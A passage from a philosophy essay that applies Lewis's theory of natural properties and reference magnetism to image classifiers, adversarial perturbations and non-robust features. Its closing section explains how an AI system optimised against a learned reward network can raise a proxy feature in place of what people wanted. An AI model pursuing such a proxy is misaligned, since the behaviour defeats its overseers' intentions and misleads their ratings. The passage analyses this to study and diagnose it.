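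*New Work for a Theory of Universals* gives another answer. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of ever-changing matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is the better candidate for a name because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his edges and because he is at the centre of many causal chains. Lewis adds that a property is more natural if it belongs only to things with such clear boundaries. Frogs have them, which is a good reason to rank "frog" above many shorter definitions. This criterion does less to separate two classes of photographs, since a photograph of a frog has no clearer edges than any other photograph.

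Williams discusses three ways to repair the measure. He was worried more generally that ordinary words may have no usable definitions in physics, but each repair would also help with the frog.

If the properties of biology and geology count as perfectly natural alongside those of physics, "frog" might have a short definition. This works less well for CIFAR-10 classes of manufactured things, such as "truck", because it is unclear how to define them even with the vocabulary of all the sciences.

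We could instead give up measuring naturalness and treat it as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others, but this wouldn't always identify the best interpretation, because an interpretation gives meanings to many words at once. Suppose a language has three words and three candidate interpretations, A, B and C. A's meanings could be more natural than B's for two of the words, B's more natural than C's for two, and C's more natural than A's for two. Without a measure, we can't add up the differences to find the best interpretation. The same problem can arise with CIFAR-10's ten labels.

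The remaining repair is to measure definitions in an ordinary language such as English, where "frog" takes one word and the sum takes thousands. But in a language with one word for each of a network's internal features, the sum might have the shorter definition. In Williams's more everyday example, French speakers use "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than the English "green". Since "green" has the shortest English definition, the measure would wrongly pull the meaning of "vert" towards green.

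Even if everyone accepted one measure of naturalness, the answer could depend on how naturalness is weighed against fit. Three rules for the example with two measurements show this. The rule "x2 is positive" has one step and disagrees with the label about 23 times in 1,000. The rule "x1 + 40·x2 is positive" has three steps and disagrees about 13 times in 1,000. The third rule is the intended property, which we assume never disagrees with the label but takes 100 steps to define. Each rule's score is its number of disagreements per 1,000 plus a penalty for each step, and the lowest score wins.

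| Price per step | x2 alone | x1 + 40·x2 | Intended property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 13 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 16 | 100 |
| 10 | 33 | 43 | 1,000 |

Each rule wins under one of these weightings of naturalness against fit. Lewis expected the vagueness of the weighting to leave only moderate indeterminacy, but here the weighting determines whether the intended property or a faint pattern is selected.

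### What the labellers meant

That calculation counts only agreement with the labels. Lewis's notion of fit covers everything people do with a word, which makes the contest much less close. People who label photographs "frog" also use the word for live frogs, and a sum of pixel values is undefined for an animal in a pond. They would also still call a picture of a dog "dog" after a slight perturbation. The sum doesn't fit their use of the word, so we can reject it as the meaning of "frog" without deciding whether it is natural.

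Kripke's sceptic would say that people's dispositions are finite and sometimes mistaken. This is a good reason to think that people's use of "plus" doesn't rule out quus. But it doesn't show that their use of "frog" fits faint pixel patterns as well as it fits frogs, because their actual use already distinguishes the two.

Weatherson's defence of Lewis gives another reason to reject the sum. Williams (2007) raised the possibility that ordinary sentences are about a complicated mathematical structure, built so that whatever people accept comes out true. Weatherson imagines O'Leary looking into an open fridge and saying, "The beer is in the fridge." If this were a mathematical claim, O'Leary would have no good reason to make it, since he knows little mathematics. It would also be hard to explain why his friend Daniels then walks to the fridge. A labeller who used "frog" to report on a sum of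 3,072 numbers would likewise have no good reason for her claim, because she never did the sum.

The experiments on networks therefore affect the meaning version only indirectly. They weaken one reason for thinking that human categories are special, which is that those categories are uniquely good for prediction. They also provide realistic cases in which the property with the shorter definition may be the wrong one. Weatherson's reading ties meaning to what is reasonable to project, and interpreting the labellers depends on what was reasonable for people with their eyes and their evidence. This holds even if a creature that saw non-robust features clearly might reasonably project them.

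Lewis's reply gives less support to the claim that a network tracks the intended property than to the claim that a person means addition. Lewis favours addition by default only if there is no evidence for quus. A network's label sometimes follows a faint pattern instead of the visible subject, which is evidence for the rival view that the network tracks the pattern. Experiments are needed to show whether a bug or interference causes this, and an appeal to naturalness can't replace them. Lewis's method also relies on finding beliefs and desires that make sense of what someone does, and a classifier that only returns labels provides very little behaviour to interpret in this way.

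### Stability as a mark of naturalness

Defenders of the reply could argue that fragility makes a property less natural. Buckner lists insensitivity to background conditions among the virtues of a good explanation. If a pattern stops indicating birds when each colour value changes by two steps out of 255, it seems unlikely to be a real division in the world. Robust training would then teach networks to prefer natural properties.

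Every property is stable under some changes and not others, so someone has to choose which changes count. In the example with two measurements, a shift of 0.2 is small compared with the natural variation of x1 but large compared with that of x2. Relative to natural variation, the equivalent shift in x1 would be 4, which would make a classifier that used only x1 wrong 99.9% of the time. A shift of 0.2 in x2 makes a classifier that uses only x2 wrong 98% of the time. When shifts are scaled to natural variation, x1, the visible measurement, is therefore slightly more fragile than x2.

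People set the limit on perturbation size where they do because smaller changes don't matter to them. A robustness requirement therefore favours the properties we track partly because we used our own eyesight to set it. Quine could accept this, since his sense of "natural" was always about creatures like us. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use stability to identify natural properties in Lewis's sense, which don't depend on whether anyone notices them.

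Testing whether a pattern survives changes to the scene or the camera, as in the tests for artefacts, would give a standard that depends less on human interests. Those interests would still affect which changes people tried, but not whether the pattern survived them.

### What depends on the explanation

The table shows how each explanation of a network's sensitivity affects the two versions of the reply.

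| What the network responds to | Learning version | Meaning version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: a predictive pattern in the things photographed | Fails, because the network learned to rely on a rival property | Loses the support of the idea that only human categories predict well |
| Bug: a weakness with no predictive pattern behind it | Survives, because the network misapplies a rule it has learned | Unaffected |
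| Artefact: a predictive pattern that comes partly from processing | Fails, because the network learned to rely on a rival property | Mostly unaffected, since Lewis could rank the pattern low |
| Interference: one stored property leaking into the readout of another | Survives if the stored properties are the intended ones | Unaffected |

More than one row can apply to the same network. The difference between a feature and an artefact matters little for predicting what a network will learn, because either can improve the network's score. It matters more for Lewis, because a trace left by the camera and a colour in the plumage could differ greatly in naturalness.

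### Learned reward functions

The gap between a learned rule and the intended one matters more when a computer searches for it. Developers often train a reward network to predict people's ratings of an AI system's outputs, then train the system to get high scores from that network. Suppose the score is x1 + 40·x2, where x1 stands for what people wanted and x2 for something that usually accompanies it. Raising x1 by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the score, while raising x2 by 0.2 adds 8, so an optimiser will mostly raise x2. Picking the highest-scoring of many good outputs has a similar effect, since on average 80% of their advantage over typical good outputs comes from x2. This resembles an adversarial attack because a finite set of human judgements fits several rules and the search finds inputs on which those rules differ. But an attacker has to stay within a small distance of an ordinary picture, whereas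 an optimiser can often move much further, so people may notice the result and correct it with new ratings. A high score for an output people dislike also doesn't show whether the reward network relied on a predictive pattern or had a bug. To find out, researchers would need to adapt the relabelling experiment by training a new reward network on the optimised outputs and their high scores, then testing whether it predicts people's ratings of ordinary outputs.
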